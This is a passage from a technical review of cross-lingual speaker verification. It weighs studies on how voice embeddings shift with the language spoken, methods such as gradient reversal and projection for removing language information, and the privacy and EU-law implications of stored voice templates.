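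Oh and colleagues also averaged each person's embeddings separately for each language. Without TidyVoice training, the cosine similarity was 0.80 between one person's averages in two languages and 0.25 between two people's averages in the same language. Putting these values into the two formulas above gives $\lambda^2\approx 0.13$ and $\gamma^2\approx 0.20$. The part that changes with the language would make up about 10% of the squared length, and everything else that speakers of one language have in common would make up about 15%.

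This estimate is rough because the 10% includes the effect of any change of microphone between a person's two languages, and the 15% includes whatever all voices have in common. But it suggests that scores between strangers alone would considerably overstate how much an embedding depends on the language being spoken at that moment.

### Languages that the training data lacks

The final TidyVoice test used 2,200 other speakers and 38 languages absent from the challenge's training and development data. The baseline's EER rose to 9.06% on the main list of pairs and to 11.59% on a list with only the new languages. According to the plan, the main list pairs a familiar language at enrolment with a new one at test, but this can't be true of every pair, because the organisers also reported results for same-language pairs on that list.

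Those results appear in Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), *Simple Language Normalization Wins*. The system is the baseline network with some language-related directions removed from its embeddings:

| One person's two recordings | Two people's recordings | Main list | New languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 6.77% | 9.23% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 7.08% | 8.44% |
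| Same language | Same language | 8.63% | 13.33% |
| Different languages | Same language | 8.93% | 12.89% |

On the main list, errors were most common when the speaker changed language and the strangers shared one. Hosseini-Kivanani concludes that this is still the hardest case, but on the new languages, errors were slightly less common when the speaker changed language than when they didn't. Strangers sharing a language had a much larger effect, raising the EER by about 2 points on the main list and more than 4 on the new languages.

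Changing language had a small effect partly because the removed directions were those along which bilingual speakers' embeddings changed most. But the error rate was also high when each person kept to one language and the strangers used different ones, which a change of language can't explain. The unmodified baseline had an EER below 1% for that combination on the development data.

Mislabelled speakers could explain some of the increase, but probably not much. The system in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) started from a general speech model trained on 143 languages and reached error rates of 3.06% and 4.34% on the same two lists. If more than a few percent of the labels were wrong, no system could do that well. The baseline network more likely has trouble telling people apart in languages that were rare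 or missing in its training.

Results for people who recorded only one language are consistent with this. Farhadipour and colleagues found that a network trained on YouTube speech had an EER of 29.51% for Odia, a language of eastern India. Further training on Common Voice speakers in 81 languages reduced it to 0.87%. The researchers warn that some languages had very few test pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

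### Bilingual speakers of Spanish and a neighbouring language

In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) tried to measure how much of the apparent language effect comes from comparing different people. Their method, taken from the earlier study *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues, 2026), measures how useful recordings in one language are for learning to recognise speakers of another.

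The method starts with a version of the speech network HuBERT trained on 147 languages. The researchers train it further to identify speakers from 1,000 recordings in one language and measure how well it verifies speakers of that language. They then repeat the training with 1,000 extra recordings, either in the same language or in a second one, and compute

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{improvement from extra recordings in the second language}}{\text{improvement from extra recordings in the same language}}$$

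The ratio would be 1 if language made no difference, and it is negative when the extra recordings made verification worse. Buitrago and colleagues found positive ratios for only 8.9% of language pairs among 44 languages. When they trained the same network to recognise a speaker's sex, 99.97% of the ratios were positive.

One reason may be that the second language always came with new speakers, so the system could again use language to help tell the training speakers apart. Language doesn't help it distinguish male from female voices, because the researchers balanced the sexes within each language.

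These tests used different people for each language. Buitrago and Hernando therefore repeated them with Common Voice contributors who had recorded both Spanish and another Iberian language. The deviation in the table measures how far the ratios lie from 1, so 0 would mean that language doesn't matter:

| Spanish and | Bilingual speakers | Deviation with different people | Deviation with the same people |
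|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 21 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| Catalan | 300 | 0.801 | 0.575 |
| Basque | 64 | 1.411 | 1.552 |
| Portuguese | 40 | 2.154 | 1.469 |

Testing the same people reduced the deviation by 28% to 40% for the three languages related to Spanish and slightly increased it for Basque. The paper concludes that differences between speakers explain part of the effect, but that language mismatch is the main cause.

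The first half of this conclusion is well supported, at least for the related languages. The second half is less certain because the researchers kept the test speakers the same but trained on different people for each language, and some of the remaining deviation could come from those people. The ratios measure how useful training data is, so they can't be converted into an error rate for a customer who changes language.

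The same study has more direct evidence from the embeddings themselves. For each bilingual speaker, Buitrago and Hernando averaged the embeddings in each language and measured the shift from one average to the other. The length of this shift isn't informative alone, since two averages of different recordings would never coincide exactly. The useful measure is whether different people's embeddings shift in the same direction, which the researchers tested with the average cosine between pairs of shifts:

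| Spanish and | Average length of the shift | Average cosine between people's shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Galician | 0.425 | 0.026 |
| Catalan | 0.516 | 0.258 |
| Basque | 0.538 | 0.248 |
| Portuguese | 0.785 | 0.421 |

If each person's shift is a common part plus an unrelated individual part, the average cosine between two people's shifts is roughly the common part's share of a shift's squared length. For Portuguese, 42% of the squared length would be common to all 40 speakers. A change of microphone is unlikely to explain this, because there is no reason to expect 40 people's microphones to change in the same way. A fixed accent or group membership could not explain it either, because the speakers are the same people in both languages.

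The common part would have a length of about 0.51 for Portuguese and 0.26 for Catalan. If the embeddings have length 1, then by the earlier formula ($2\delta^2$ for a shift of length $2\delta$), the cosine between a person's embeddings in the two languages drops by 0.13 for Portuguese, 0.03 for Catalan and almost nothing for Galician, which sounds very similar to Spanish. The exact values are specific to this network, which was only briefly trained in speaker recognition. The shift also doesn't explain everything, because Basque has shifts similar to Catalan's but a much larger deviation.

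### Do people make the same mistake?

If people sound different in another language, some loss of similarity is reasonable, and listeners should notice it too. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 speaker-recognition networks with 40 listeners. The speakers were ten women who had learned both Cantonese and English early in life. Each said two short phrases in each language, which gave 40 pairs from the same speaker and 180 from different speakers.

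On average, the networks scored same-speaker pairs higher than different-speaker pairs by 0.19 when both phrases were in Cantonese, 0.21 when both were in English, and 0.16 when the languages differed. The published averages imply that mixing languages mainly lowered the same-speaker scores, which averaged roughly 0.75, compared with 0.79 in Cantonese and 0.82 in English. Different-speaker pairs averaged between about 0.59 and 0.61 throughout. That is unusually high for different people, so the researchers may have rescaled the cosines to run from 0 to 1, but this wouldn't affect the comparison between languages.

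The listeners also rated mixed-language pairs as less similar, especially when both phrases came from the same woman. Half of the listeners knew no Cantonese, but Xu and colleagues report that knowing it had no significant effect on the ratings. The networks' scores correlated moderately with the listeners' ratings, at 0.44 on average. So part of the drop in similarity probably reflects a change that people can hear, and not just a lack of bilingual speakers in the training data.

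The drop still matters, since a bank needs to recognise its customer even if the voice has changed. But the study measures average similarity rather than error rates, and it uses only ten speakers and clips of less than two seconds, so it gives little idea of how often a network would reject a bilingual caller.

### TitaNet itself

None of these studies tested TitaNet on people who changed language. *Zero-Shot Multi-Lingual Speaker Verification in Clinical Trials* (Akram, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on patients speaking English, German, Danish, Spanish or Arabic, but only compared recordings in the same language. TitaNet had the lowest EER of three networks for German, Danish and Spanish. All three networks did notably worse on Arabic, but language may not be the cause, because the Arabic speakers had schizophrenia while the others had Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment.

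The closest evidence comes from ECAPA-TDNN, which shares TitaNet's squeeze-and-excitation blocks, attention pooling and training loss. Oh and colleagues tested two VoxCeleb-trained versions of ECAPA-TDNN on the TidyVoice development pairs. These had EERs of 4.15% and 4.70%, compared with 2.94% to 3.32% for four ResNets also trained on VoxCeleb. TitaNet would probably make more errors on cross-lingual trials too, but the increase could be quite different because its training also included telephone calls.

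Running TitaNet on the same development pairs would settle this. The recordings are public and labeled by speaker and language, and no new training would be necessary. They could also provide the bilingual test still missing for the Spanish latent, although a latent from telephone calls might respond differently to read speech.

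## Can the extra information be removed without harming recognition?

On current evidence, the extra information can be removed only in part without harming recognition. Training can make the language spoken harder to read from an embedding while recognition improves, but nobody has shown that any method removes it completely, and some attempts have damaged recognition badly. A bank can help bilingual customers without removing this information, because it only needs scores that don't depend on the language. That is much easier to achieve than an embedding that doesn't reveal the language, which is what someone who wants privacy needs.

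### Gradient reversal

The usual method of removal is to train the speaker network against a language classifier. Engineers attach the classifier to the embedding during training and discard it afterwards. Each training step works like this:

1. The network computes an embedding for a clip whose speaker and language are known.
2. One layer predicts the speaker from the embedding, and the classifier predicts the language.
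3. Training adjusts the classifier's own weights so that it predicts the language better.
4. The classifier's error also has a gradient with respect to the embedding, which gives the change that would make the language easier to predict.
5. A gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the classifier multiplies this gradient by a negative number. The speaker network therefore changes in the opposite direction, and the language becomes harder to predict.

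Li and colleagues used this method in their system for the TidyVoice contest. Their combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}(\mathbf{e})+\lambda_{\text{lang}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}\big(\text{GRL}(\mathbf{e})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}$ is the speaker loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}$ is the classifier's loss, and GRL is the reversal layer, which passes the embedding on unchanged. The weights $\theta$ of the speaker network follow the gradient

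$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda_{\text{lang}}\lambda_{\text{GRL}}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}}{\partial\theta}$$

Li and colleagues set both $\lambda$s to 0.1, so the reversed gradient has a weight of only 0.01.

If the method works, the classifier ends up guessing. This is only weak evidence that the information has been removed, because the network was trained to defeat just that one classifier. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* cites earlier work on text in which adversarial training reduced the unwanted information but did not eliminate it. That work recommended checking with independent classifiers.

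A convincing claim of removal therefore has to pass a test with two parts:

- A new nonlinear probe, trained on the finished embeddings and tested on new speakers, does no better than guessing the most common language.
- The EER on speakers and languages absent from training is no higher than for the same network trained without the removal step.

Either part is easy to pass alone. An embedding of all zeros defeats every probe, and an ordinary network keeps its EER.

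### Why removing language can remove identity

A Spanish accent helps to recognise someone speaking English, but it also helps a language classifier guess that a clip is in Spanish, because most people with that accent in the training data are speaking Spanish. Gradient reversal penalises anything that helps the classifier, so it pushes the network to discard the accent along with the language. The same applies to habits of rhythm and intonation common among speakers of one language.

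Removing language information conflicts most with recognition when every training speaker uses only one language. A classifier can then learn which language each person speaks, so an embedding that identifies the speaker also reveals the language. Hiding the language from such a classifier requires confusing speakers of different languages with each other.

Training on bilingual speakers reduces this conflict but doesn't eliminate it. If each person speaks two languages equally often, knowing the speaker narrows the language to two, so a guess is right half the time. Li and colleagues note that speakers in the TidyVoice training data typically have two or three languages.

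### Results on the TidyVoice recordings

Three research teams trained speaker networks with gradient reversal and measured the EER on the same development pairs:

| Team | Network | No adversary | Plain adversary | Anchored adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini-Kivanani | ResNet, 34 layers | 2.97% | 4.39% | |
| Li and colleagues | w2v-BERT 2.0 | 0.950% | 0.937% | |
| Shangguan and colleagues | ResNet, 293 layers | 1.63% | 1.53% | 1.52% |
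| Shangguan and colleagues | ResNet, 100 layers | 1.25% | 1.07% | 0.98% |
| Shangguan and colleagues | w2v-BERT 2.0 | 1.25% | 0.96% | 0.91% |

Hosseini-Kivanani found that the adversary narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest language combinations but raised the overall error rate by almost half. A stronger adversary may explain much of the difference from Li and colleagues' result. Hosseini-Kivanani gave the language loss a weight of 0.5 and raised the reversal strength to 1. If the two multiply, as they do in Li and colleagues' system, the reversed gradient became about 50 times as strong as theirs.

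Li and colleagues' gain is too small to mean much. Changing the speaker loss alone had lowered their EER from 1.191% to 0.950%. They didn't run a probe, so it isn't clear whether the network lost any information about language. On the list with only new languages, their system had an EER of 5.02% with gradient reversal and 4.34% without it, but the two versions also had different training data, so this doesn't show that reversal did harm.

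Shangguan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-LoRA*, tried to aim the adversary at language more precisely. They started with a pretrained network and froze it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, then adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$:

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}$$

$\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a scale. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 33,000 weights instead of a million. Dual-LoRA trains two sets of corrections, one for producing a speaker embedding and the other for producing a language embedding.

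Shangguan and colleagues use the same language classifier on the language embedding and the speaker embedding. The classifier first learns to identify languages from the language embedding, the "anchor". They then also apply it to the speaker embedding through a reversal layer, with a weight that rises from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.5 over three passes through the data. They argue that anchoring the classifier this way makes it target real differences between languages rather than traits that merely correlate with them. After training, they discard the language corrections and the classifier.

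They also trained a probe to identify the language from the w2v-BERT speaker embeddings. It was correct 72.7% of the time without an adversary, 55.0% with a plain adversary and 49.0% with the anchored one. Speaker recognition improved at each step, so removing some language information did not harm it here.

The paper's abstract nonetheless claims that standard adversarial training makes networks worse at telling speakers apart. Its own results contradict this, since that training improved all three networks and produced two thirds to nine tenths of the total gain. The argument for the anchor also has a gap, because a classifier trained on the language embedding can still rely on accent, which helps to predict language.

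An accuracy of 49.0% is far from complete removal. Always answering "English" would be right only about 23% of the time, since that is English's share of the development recordings, according to Hosseini-Kivanani. Shangguan and colleagues don't report whether the probe's training and test sets included the same speakers, so it is unclear how much language information remains. If they did, the probe could reach about 50% by recognising each speaker and guessing between that person's two languages, and the embedding might contain almost nothing else about language. If the test speakers were new, a good deal of language information remains.

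Shangguan and colleagues came third of 42 teams in the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge, with an EER of 2.84% on the new languages. But their system combined three networks that had first been trained on 18,000 hours of speech in 396 languages. They report no result on the new languages without the adversary, so its contribution to that EER is unknown.

### Synthetic bilinguals

Recordings of one person speaking several languages are scarce, so Menta (2026) generated them for *LASE* with a commercial speech synthesiser, using eight voices that each read 50 sentences in English, Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. LASE adds a small trainable network to a frozen WavLM and produces an embedding of 256 numbers. One loss trains the network to place clips of the same voice close together and clips of different voices far apart. A reversed classifier for the four languages trains it to remove language information.

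Menta measured how much the similarity between two clips of the same voice drops when their languages differ. Cosines from different networks have different scales, so the last column divides the drop by the distance between the typical same-voice and different-voice scores within a language:

| Voices | Network | Drop | Drop as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western accents, used in training | WavLM | 0.083 | 25% |
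| | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.107 | 35% |
| | LASE | 0.013 | 2% |
| Indian accents, new | WavLM | 0.006 | 4% |
| | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.044 | 15% |
| | LASE | 0.026 | 7% |

LASE works well on new sentences from the eight voices it trained on. On eight new voices, it did better than ECAPA-TDNN, but its drop was larger than the ordinary WavLM speaker network's. The 95% interval for LASE on these voices is wide, from −0.04 to 0.08. The two sets of voices also differ in accent, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the voices being new.

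The synthetic audio is a more serious limitation. The synthesiser produces a plausible Telugu version of a voice, but a real bilingual person's voice may change differently between languages. Menta also kept only clips that the WavLM speaker network scored as sufficiently similar to the voice's first English clip, which removed 30% of the training clips. This filter removes the cases where the voice changed most and favours WavLM in the comparison. The clips also lack the changes in room and microphone found in real recordings.

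LASE has not yet been shown to pass either part of the removal test. The paper reports no EER and no results from a new probe, only that the classifier stayed near chance during training. In synthetic conversations built from its training voices, LASE was no better than ECAPA-TDNN at grouping a speaker's clips across languages (78.8% against 78.9%), although Menta points out that LASE needed far fewer speaker-labelled clips.

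### Sex, age and accent

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning* tested gradient reversal on recordings from 11,209 Common Voice contributors, all in English although the paper's title includes "Multilingual". The speaker network learned without speaker labels, by matching two altered versions of the same clip. The paper then applied gradient reversal through three classifiers to try to remove the speaker's sex, age group and accent from the embeddings.

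The EER was 23.8% at the weakest setting and rose to 40.1%, close to guessing, when the adversary was 25 times stronger. At that point, a linear probe still identified the speaker's sex 67.5% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer did so 70.0% of the time, compared with about 90% originally. Such a large rise in error is unsurprising here because sex helps to distinguish speakers, and this network was already much weaker than those in the contest.

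The probe scores are hard to interpret because the groups of speakers differ in size. About 80% of the speakers are men, so if the test set has the same mix, always answering "man" would score higher than either probe. For accent, the nonlinear probe scored 41% at every strength of the adversary, while always answering "American" would score about 51% with the same mix. The probe may hardly have detected accent, in which case its steady score can't show whether the adversary removed accent information. Balanced accuracy would have made these results clearer.

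In the paper's review of earlier studies, sex is the easiest trait to predict, accent is harder and age is the hardest. The paper's own probes scored higher on age (38% to 45%) than on accent (26% to 30%), but random guessing would too, because there were three age groups and five accent groups. The only part of the ranking that both sets of results support is that sex is the easiest.

The researchers also tried splitting the embedding into two parts, one trained to hold the three traits and the other trained to exclude them, with a penalty for correlation between the parts. In most settings, sex was harder to predict from the second part than from the embedding after gradient reversal. But the second part barely identified speakers, with an EER between 41% and 69%, where guessing gives 50%.

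### Better recognition with little removal

Two speaker networks can differ greatly in how well they handle a change of language, even when a classifier identifies the language almost equally well from both. *LASPA* (Menon, Gohil and colleagues, 2025) trained a speaker encoder and a language encoder together without gradient reversal, penalizing correlation between their embeddings. A decoder had to reconstruct the spectrogram from both embeddings, which encouraged the language encoder to keep what the speaker encoder dropped.

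LASPA, a training method meant to separate language from speaker identity, lowered ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate (EER) from 4.90% to 2.07% on the bilingual VoxCeleb1-B test, and from 20.60% to 11.95% on a separate collection in English and five Indian languages. But a classifier could still identify the language from LASPA embeddings 78.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% to 91.1% for four ordinary networks.

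Separating language accounts for only part of this improvement. For a small ResNet, Menon and colleagues report that EER fell from 9.69% to 5.88%, but it fell to 7.00% when they trained the same network without any of the language components. Only 1.12 of the 3.81 percentage points can therefore be credited to those components. For ReDimNet, the strongest network they tried, EER fell only from 1.66% to 1.62%.

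### Changing the training data

Adding noise and echo to the training clips takes little effort, but the background was still easy to identify from x-vectors trained this way. The added noise and echo also can't change the language someone is speaking.

Li and colleagues used voice cloning with Qwen3-TTS to generate 349,500 clips of the training speakers in ten languages. Training on the real recordings alone gave an EER of 0.950% on the development pairs. Adding all the synthetic clips raised it to 0.999%, so the extra languages didn't help. Training on the synthetic clips alone gave 1.022%, which suggests that cloning could be useful where few real recordings exist.

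A simpler change is to choose training clips so that language doesn't help identify the speaker. Oh and colleagues trained a network to match each clip to the right person in a small group who all spoke the same language. This cut the EER of a 34-layer ResNet from 2.91% with ordinary training to 1.38%. In the hardest case, where the customer changes language and the impostor shares a language with the customer, the EER fell from 4.94% to 2.24%.

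For a 100-layer ResNet, ordinary training gave 2.63%, small groups with mixed languages gave 1.54%, and small groups with one language each gave 1.18%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on small groups, and the rest came from keeping each group to one language. Oh and colleagues chose their settings on the same development pairs and did not report a probe or results on new languages.

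### Projecting directions out

Once a network is finished, the simplest way to remove something is to delete a direction from its embeddings. If the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ points from the average of one group to the average of another, the new embedding is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}=\mathbf{e}-(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

*Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch* (2022) describes a system that deletes one such direction, for the speaker's sex, before scoring. Deleting one direction is enough to make the average embeddings of two groups equal, but the averages of 40 languages can differ along as many as 39 directions, so deleting one would leave most of the differences.

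Hosseini-Kivanani therefore removed several. For each speaker with at least two languages, the method subtracts the average embedding in one language from the average in the other. It then finds the $k$ directions along which these differences are largest, puts them in the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{V}$, and deletes them all:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}=\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{e}$$

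Deleting 30 of the 256 dimensions gave the best result, and deleting 50 was slightly worse. This method is more selective than gradient reversal, because an accent that a person keeps in both languages cancels out when one embedding is subtracted from the other. However, some of the deleted dimensions may represent recording conditions, since the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a change of microphone between the two languages.

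The EER on the development pairs fell from 2.70% to 2.18%, a 19% reduction. This overstates the benefit, because Hosseini-Kivanani found the directions using the same speakers. On the main list of new speakers, the EER fell from 8.92% to 8.40%, a 6% reduction. On the list with only new languages, the system scored 12.15%, slightly worse than the official baseline's 11.59%, and there is no result for the same system without the deletion. Hosseini-Kivanani nevertheless concludes that the benefit carries over to unseen languages.

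Hosseini-Kivanani did not run a probe afterwards, so the language may well still be readable from the remaining dimensions. But the six per cent reduction in errors on new speakers is worthwhile, because the method needs no retraining and adds one matrix multiplication per recording.

### Correcting the score

A system can also leave the embedding unchanged and correct the similarity score. In the invented example with Spanish and English, a change of language lowered every score by 0.40. If the language of each recording is available, the system can add 0.40 back to the score when the languages differ, and one threshold then works for all pairs.

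Thienpondt and colleagues let a logistic regression learn the size of the correction. The corrected score is

$$s'=w_s s+\mathbf{w}_q\cdot\mathbf{q}+b$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\mathbf{q}$ contains other facts about the pair, such as the lengths of the recordings. They added the distance between the two languages as judged by a separate language classifier. On the validation set with many cross-lingual pairs, this lowered the EER from 2.11% to 1.63%. On the standard VoxCeleb1 test, where such pairs are rare, mistakes by the language classifier raised it slightly, from 0.50% to 0.55%.

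The result was weaker on the contest's test set than on the validation set. The correction and a change in the training clips together lowered the test EER only from 2.78% to 2.72%, but a measure that weights the two kinds of error differently improved by 12%. Thienpondt and colleagues suspect that many of the test clips were too short for reliable language identification, since they lasted under four seconds.

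Li and colleagues instead corrected for recording conditions, using a regression on each recording's length, its signal-to-noise ratio and the magnitude of its embedding vector. The regression used no information about language. It lowered the EER on the new languages from 5.02% to 4.45% without changing the network. None of the adversarial systems in the contest has a comparable before-and-after result on those languages.

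This kind of correction does not change what the embedding reveals. It can stop a bank from rejecting a customer who switches to English, but anyone who obtains the stored embedding can still run a language probe on it.

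## What does this mean for trusting and auditing audio models?

A bank that buys a speaker-recognition system often knows little more about it than its error rate on a public test. Because embeddings vary with recording conditions and language, the error rate may be different on the bank's own calls, and may be much higher for some customers than for others. The stored embeddings also reveal information about customers beyond their identity.

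### Reliability on real calls

Gautam tested speaker networks for voice agents, programs that talk to callers and have to ignore a television or a colleague in the background. The benchmark came from 400 real customer calls. The first 15 seconds of each call served as enrolment. Gautam then inserted another real caller's speech into the later silences, at no more than half the call's peak amplitude. A second test used live traffic, with labels from human annotators. In both tests the networks had to judge segments of about a second or less. The table gives the EERs, including those after two denoising programs, DeepFilterNet and DTLN, had cleaned the benchmark audio:

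| Network | Benchmark | With DeepFilterNet | With DTLN | Live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM++ | 28.69% | 30.72% | 30.38% | 31.31–31.81% (three versions) |
| TitaNet (large) | 29.62% | 33.18% | 29.96% | 31.13% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 29.78% | 32.16% | 29.33% | 51.34% |
| TitaNet (small) | 29.83% | 34.72% | 31.34% | 30.57% |
| SpeakerNet | 47.54% | 51.81% | 47.41% | 46.13% |

ECAPA-TDNN did about as well as TitaNet on the benchmark but no better than guessing on live calls. Gautam attributes this drop to real channel and codec conditions and concludes that a benchmark alone isn't enough for choosing a network. The advice is sensible, but the explanation is doubtful because the benchmark also consisted of real calls and no other network got worse by more than about 3 points.

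A fault in the setup is at least as likely. ECAPA-TDNN's equal-error threshold on live calls was 0.0012, so about half of its scores were below zero, both for the right speaker and for everyone else. Unrelated random vectors would produce the same result. Real ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of two strangers usually have a positive cosine similarity, as Reuter and Jessen's averages show. If the audio had made all callers sound alike, the scores should have been high, as they were for SpeakerNet, whose threshold was 0.80. Different settings for the enrolment and test embeddings could explain scores around zero. Sending one file through both paths would check this, because the two embeddings should be identical if the settings match.

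The live test also differed from the benchmark because its EER partly reflects how well a network rejects noise. The test's 11,070 weighted samples included 6,661 from the user, 1,328 from background speakers and 1,200 of noise, leaving 1,881 that the paper doesn't describe. The published error counts fit only if all 4,409 samples beyond the user's 6,661 counted as impostors, so background speakers made up only 30% of them.

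At its equal-error threshold, even the best network, the small TitaNet, accepted an estimated 4,632 segments from the user and 1,352 others, so 23% of the accepted segments were not from the user. Gautam recommends a stricter threshold because the user can repeat a rejected sentence, but accepting a stranger's speech can disrupt the conversation.

Denoising raised the EER in eight of the ten comparisons. Gautam attributes this to DeepFilterNet smoothing out fine detail in the spectrum that distinguishes voices. But denoising also changed which segments were in the test. DeepFilterNet made about 360 quiet background utterances too faint for the speech detector, and if those were easy to reject, losing them would raise the EER even without damage to the voices. Cutting the denoised audio at the same points as the original would separate the two effects. In a real system, losing those utterances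 would help, because the agent would never respond to them.

### What a stored embedding reveals

Pluth and colleagues kept their customers' calls private but wrote that "the embeddings contain no private information". Their own results contradict this, since a single latent was enough to identify Spanish speech with high accuracy. The embeddings are also designed to recognise people, so anyone with the same network and a recording of one caller could search for that caller among the roughly 29,000 speakers in the collection. At a false-acceptance rate of 1%, the search would return about 290 other speakers and, most likely, the right one.

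Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tested what else an attacker could learn. They trained classifiers on ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of 5,994 celebrities and tested them on new speakers. Their baseline guesses at random in proportion to how common each answer is. If answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the test data, that baseline is right with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. Always giving the commonest answer is a stronger baseline, and the published figures limit how well it could do:

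| Trait | Random guess | Commonest answer (estimate) | One clip | All of a speaker's clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 55% | 66% | 99% | 99% |
| Age (3 groups) | 71% | 82–83% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent (29 groups) | 39% | at most 62% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession (6 groups) | 42% | at most 63% | 53% | 60% |

The embeddings clearly reveal sex. They also reveal accent when many clips are available, although "accent" here means the nationality given on Wikipedia. The evidence for age and profession is much weaker than the comparison with random guessing suggests, because a classifier that ignored the embedding might do just as well.

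Traits inferred from a clip can help an attacker identify the speaker even with no other recording of them to compare it with. Rahman and colleagues matched four inferred traits from one clip against the true traits of 72 people, and picked at random among those who matched. They named the right person 28% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. The 28% may be too high, because the reported rates may leave out clips that matched nobody. For speech disguised by one anonymisation program, they report 38% correct, but a correct match requires all four traits to be right, and the classifier got the profession right in only 26% of clips.

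Embeddings contain some information about health, though it is harder to read. For *HPP-Voice* (2025), Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues recorded Hebrew-speaking adults counting aloud in a laboratory and compared 14 kinds of embedding. The x-vector, combined with age, best predicted sleep apnoea in men. Given one man with moderate to severe apnoea and one without, this combination ranked them correctly 64% of the time, compared with 57% for age alone. Differences in recording conditions are unlikely to explain the result, because all participants used the same kind of studio setup. The researchers did not adjust for body weight, which is linked to apnoea and may affect the voice.

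A score this weak can't diagnose anyone, but it could be useful to an insurer with many voice templates. About 15% of the men had apnoea, but if the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, about 29% of the tenth of men with the highest scores would have it.

Networks built for other purposes can leak identity too. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested embeddings for general sounds, such as alarms and traffic, by giving an attacker one two-second clip of each speaker. Of the networks tested, CLAP leaked the most about who was speaking and YAMNet the least. The study also measured how closely each embedding was related to ECAPA-TDNN's. That measure alone would be weak evidence about identity, because ECAPA-TDNN embeddings also encode recording conditions, and two embeddings could be related because both encode the microphone.

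A privacy test can also miss a leak, which could lead an auditor to declare speech safe when it isn't. *VoxGuard* (2025) compared embeddings of anonymised speech by cosine similarity, and the results for sex and accent were mostly no better than chance. But logistic regression on pretrained embeddings classified both almost perfectly in the less strict of its two setups.

A stolen template can help an attacker imitate its owner. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) describes template reconstruction attacks, which use a stored embedding to construct data that the system will accept. Earlier researchers did this for voices by querying the embedding network, without seeing its weights. A bank therefore can't assume that voice templates are as hard to reverse as well-protected password hashes, and customers can't change their voices after a leak as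 they would a password.

### The position in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of biometric data for identification. It treats data about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics as biometric if technical processing makes it possible to identify the person uniquely. A bank's voice templates fit that description. It is less clear how the law should treat embeddings that the bank passes on without names.

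On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, the definition of personal data would stay the same, but a new article would clarify when pseudonymised data counts as personal. The same data could be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no means reasonably likely to identify the people. Critics see this as narrowing the definition in practice, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports their concern that user IDs and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the law.

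A company that receives embeddings without names might claim to be such a recipient. The claim is weaker than it would be for random customer numbers, because a company that can run the same network needs only a recording of someone's voice to look for that person in the collection.

The package would also make some uses of biometric data easier. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, describes a proposed condition that would allow biometric authentication under the user's sole control. A template that stays on a customer's phone might qualify, but one stored in a bank's central database probably would not. None of these GDPR changes is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its position.

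The AI Act, a separate law, covers how a system is used as well as its data. Biometric Update's *EU publishes digital omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* lists biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition among the uses that can count as high-risk. A bank that ran an accent probe on its voice templates could be doing biometric categorisation with a system it bought only for verification. The same article reports a proposal to move the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The EU adopted the AI part of the digital omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

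### Traces of synthetic speech

The extra information can also be useful. For *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, researchers computed TitaNet embeddings of a woman reading aloud and of synthetic copies of her voice, then trained a logistic regression to tell them apart. They compared this with the same method on 20 general measurements of the sound's spectrum. To imitate an attacker covering their tracks, they also added noise to some clips, compressed others and did both to a third group:

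| Source of the copies | EER with TitaNet | EER with spectral measurements | EER with TitaNet, altered audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Uberduck | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| WaveFake | 3.3% | 19.7% | 13.9% |

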